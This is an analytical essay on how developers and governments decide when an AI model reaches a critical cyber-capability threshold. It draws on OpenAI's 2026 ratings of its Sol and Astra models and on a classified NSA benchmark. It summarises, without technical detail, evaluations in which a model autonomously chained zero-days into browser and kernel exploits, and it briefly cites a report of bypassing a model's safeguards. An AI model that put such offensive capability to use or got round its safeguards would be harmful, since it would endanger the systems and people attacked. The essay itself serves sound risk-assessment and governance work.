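A fixed test fits into the rule as one piece of evidence. Take a test that 90% of models past the line would pass, along with 20% of those below it. An assessor who starts at 10% should move to 33% after a pass and to about 1% after a failure, so with a 10% action point the test decides the matter. An assessor who starts at 50% should still be at 11% after a failure:

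(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

and should act whatever the result. People who disagree about whether a failed test clears a model may really be disagreeing about how likely it was to be dangerous before the test.

The costs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues estimate the cost of missing a dangerous model by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does. Their central figures imply that giving the public unrestricted access to a model at Mythos Preview's level would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year, or $5.6 billion a month. If a month's delay cost $500 million, the developer should act when the probability that the model has reached that level exceeds about 8%. But they scale their figures from an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. That range alone moves the threshold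 from 31% down to 4%, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative guesses.

The right threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the 9-to-1 ratio is right for society, but the company would bear only a third of the damage from a miss. Its own ratio is then 3 to 1, and it would not stop until the probability reached 25%. Between 10% and 25%, a company acting purely in its own interest would carry on when the public would want it to stop. The distortion can also run the other way, because defenders who have to wait for a useful tool bear some of the harm from a false alarm. The damage from a serious attack is probably the larger of the harms that a company can leave to others, and this is a better argument for outside decision-makers than suspicion of bad faith.

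### OpenAI's decisions from February to September 2026

OpenAI has made four decisions that these ideas can be tested on.

In February 2026 OpenAI released what it calls the first model "we treated as High capability in cybersecurity". "Treated as" is weaker than "found to be", and it fits a company acting before it is sure. The Last Ones trigger would not have been met then, because neither GPT-5.3 Codex nor Claude Opus 4.6, both released that month, finished the range in ten runs. The first completions came in April. In this case, expert judgement led to caution about two months earlier than the fixed test would have.

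GPT-5.6 Sol, broadly released in July, is harder to assess. OpenAI rated it High, not Critical. There is a good case for that rating, since Irregular found clear limits against hardened targets and Sol later failed every run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Yet Sol had also found zero-days in current phones and in a widely used database, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month. These findings don't show that Sol met the definition of Critical, but the question in July was whether the probability that it did was below 10%, or whatever figure followed from how OpenAI weighed the consequences. OpenAI published neither the probability nor how it weighed the consequences, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to Sol as to Astra.

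OpenAI moved quickly on Astra. The evaluations that led to concern came from "the past few days", the company reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, and it published the next day. It also took account of how disruptive the precautions would be, pausing only the work that didn't meet the new security controls. This is close to following the rule, although OpenAI doesn't mention any such rule.

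The finding on 1 September that Astra "meets" the threshold changed less than its wording suggests, because the stricter controls had already been in place for weeks. OpenAI announced the finding and its judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release at the same time, and the model went on sale two days later. The formal rating was therefore mainly a condition for selling the model, since it determined which safeguards OpenAI had to show were sufficient.

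A fixed test based on Zero Energy would have led to the same decisions OpenAI made about both models, since Sol never completed the range and Astra completed it every time it finished a run. But AISI didn't publish those results until December, and the verdict could have been challenged because of the setup error AISI found. In August there was no agreed test that was hard enough. OpenAI had replaced several of its older hacking tests, so it had not fixed the set it used for Astra well in advance. It did run Sol on many of the new tests for comparison, which makes the jump between the two models credible even though there was no pass mark.

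### Astra against the definition

OpenAI's most important evidence came from long attacks on real products. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, ordinary debugging tools and access to the web, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They were allowed to intervene for safety and to check results, but not to offer ideas or steer the research. This rule directly addresses the "without human intervention" part of the definition, because researchers normally steer AI a lot when they work with it.

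Astra spent 29 hours on the browser. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the real product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in the kernel of a hardened operating system and turn one into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

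The mistake with the browser gives some support to both sides of the dispute. An automatic test would have recorded a success after 29 hours, even though the target was weaker than the one the testers had in mind, and it took experts to notice the difference. But a developer that had specified the target precisely beforehand might have avoided the mistake.

Irregular's results cover more targets but are less favourable. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), and its solutions included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. One of these let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. The table compares the evidence with the wording of the exploit condition.

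| Wording | Evidence that Astra meets it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Browser, kernel and Irregular's targets | Little |
| All severity levels | Full control of a computer, open access to a database | The phrase is unclear |
| Many systems | 86 FrontierCyber challenges | Only two products in OpenAI's own expert-led tests |
| Hardened | Stable release of a browser, hardened kernel | Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
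| Critical systems | Browsers, operating systems and databases run almost everywhere | No published attack on, say, a power station's controls |
| Without human intervention | Experts could not give ideas | Experts asked Astra to continue on the stable release |

The best argument for the rating is that each set of results supplies evidence the other lacks. OpenAI's results show that Astra can get through strong defences, and Irregular's show that it can break into many kinds of product. Irregular also tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access, dozens of assistants and up to 41 hours on one target. Success under generous conditions is enough to prove that the ability exists, even if the model fails under tighter ones. Astra's score of only 52% on Irregular's tests of evading detection doesn't matter here, because the exploit condition covers finding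 and building exploits.

The best argument that the definition hasn't been met is that it requires many hardened systems, and nobody has shown that. Where many targets were attacked, Irregular doesn't consider them fully hardened, and the evidence on hardened targets covers only two products. Combining these results doesn't show success against many hardened systems. OpenAI chose the two products and has withheld their names and configurations while the flaws may remain unpatched, so outsiders can't yet check how hardened the products were.

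The case for the rating seems slightly stronger than the case against it. Browsers and operating-system kernels are among the most closely examined software, so a model that breaks one of each within two days, without advice, will probably manage others like them. This is a judgement rather than something OpenAI measured, since nobody has reported testing those other targets. Testing one or two more products, chosen by somebody else, would have added more evidence than another perfect score on ExploitBench, where scores may be inflated because the model saw old flaws in its training data.

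OpenAI's decision to act on 7 August is much less open to dispute. Anyone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Astra meets the definition should accept that the decision was right, and the doubts in the table are far too weak to bring the chance below 10%.

The other condition for Critical, new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish, had less support when OpenAI made its decision. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long operations, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded 59% of the time on average, about twice Sol's rate. Its evasion score was no better than Sol's 56%. AISI later judged that the Zero Energy results support the rating. That judgement mainly concerns this condition, so it gives OpenAI's conclusion a second basis. AISI did not check the browser and kernel attacks that OpenAI had relied on.

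OpenAI's rating of its own model is also easier to believe because it went against the company's business interests. If those interests had swayed its judgement, OpenAI would more likely have rated Astra just below Critical. Having the most dangerous model in the world has some advertising value, but probably not enough to outweigh paused work and a delayed release. OpenAI's judgement will be harder to trust if it rates a future model just below Critical.

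### Combining the two

A developer could combine the two methods. Passing a fixed test would always trigger the safeguards, and experts could raise the rating of a model that failed but never lower the rating of one that passed. Anterola and colleagues intend their minimum to work in roughly this way, since companies could be stricter but not looser.

Such an arrangement produces more false alarms and fewer misses. If, for example, the test and the experts each miss 30% of the models that have crossed the threshold and wrongly flag 10% of those that haven't, and their errors are independent, the arrangement misses 9% and wrongly flags 19%. When half of all models have crossed and a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the expected harm per model falls from 1.4 times that of a false alarm to 0.5 times. The real gain would be smaller, because the experts also see the test result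 and so their errors won't be fully independent of the test's. Even with independent errors, the arrangement would make things worse if a false alarm did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a miss.

Experts could also adopt the best features of a fixed test. Before seeing any results, they could name the targets, write down what result would change their minds and state a probability. Outsiders could then compare the final decision with what the experts had said it would depend on.

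### Who should hold the pen

OpenAI judges its own models, and the law adds little outside control. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing any common standard, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer commitments that are hard to break.

Outside testers can help only if they have access, and developers can withdraw it. AISI, the British institute, tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it the Mythos 5.1 model in early September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic later that month to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. So although AISI later gave the most detailed outside support for a Critical rating, it can't count on getting access to the next candidate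 in time.

In early December 2026, six firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month as part of an accord with the US administration (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The auditor is to "monitor model safety", but it is unclear whether that includes checking a capability rating. The companies will choose and pay the auditor themselves.

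### The classified benchmark in Washington

The United States has tried giving the decision to an intelligence agency. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, required several departments to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US government systems, decides whether a model has reached the threshold after consulting other officials.

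Crossing this line has different consequences from crossing one in a company framework. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order requires no safeguards and states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

In form, this combines a fixed threshold with an official's judgement. It has one clear advantage over a company's own rating, because the NSA doesn't profit from selling the model. One reason to keep the test secret is that a published benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Secrecy should also help prevent contamination.

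But it removes most of the advantages of a fixed test. Hickok objects that researchers and smaller companies can't know where the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The government could apply different thresholds to different companies' models without anyone outside knowing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch errors.

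To remedy this, it proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and they depend on government departments for money rather than on AI companies. Some also already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so the proposal would protect the process better from influence by developers than from influence by the government.

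The outcome of the process is only partly known. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, one of several gaps listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No published document shows whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered model, or whether the agency's threshold is close to OpenAI's.

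Semafor's columnist gives a less worrying explanation for the secrecy, that there is not much to hide yet. In this view, nobody can certify a model as safe, and the framework mainly gives the government early notice of upcoming models. If so, the designation is closer to a request for a preview than to a finding about ability, and critics may be expecting more from it than it was designed to do.

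Events before the framework existed make that harder to accept. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed a report from Amazon about bypassing the model's safeguards and was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

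The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Both groups are advocates, and the government might well have had good reasons for acting on either model, but outsiders can't check them. In June it restricted models based on a judgement with no published test behind it. It has had a test since August but won't publish it.

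A government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the rule. It could state how many targets the benchmark includes, what protections they have, how many attempts a model gets and what success rate makes it a covered model. After testing, it could publish each model's result by name. An adversary would learn little from knowing that a model broke into 12 of 30 fully patched systems. Developers would know the threshold, and the public could see whether the government kept it the same for the next company's model.
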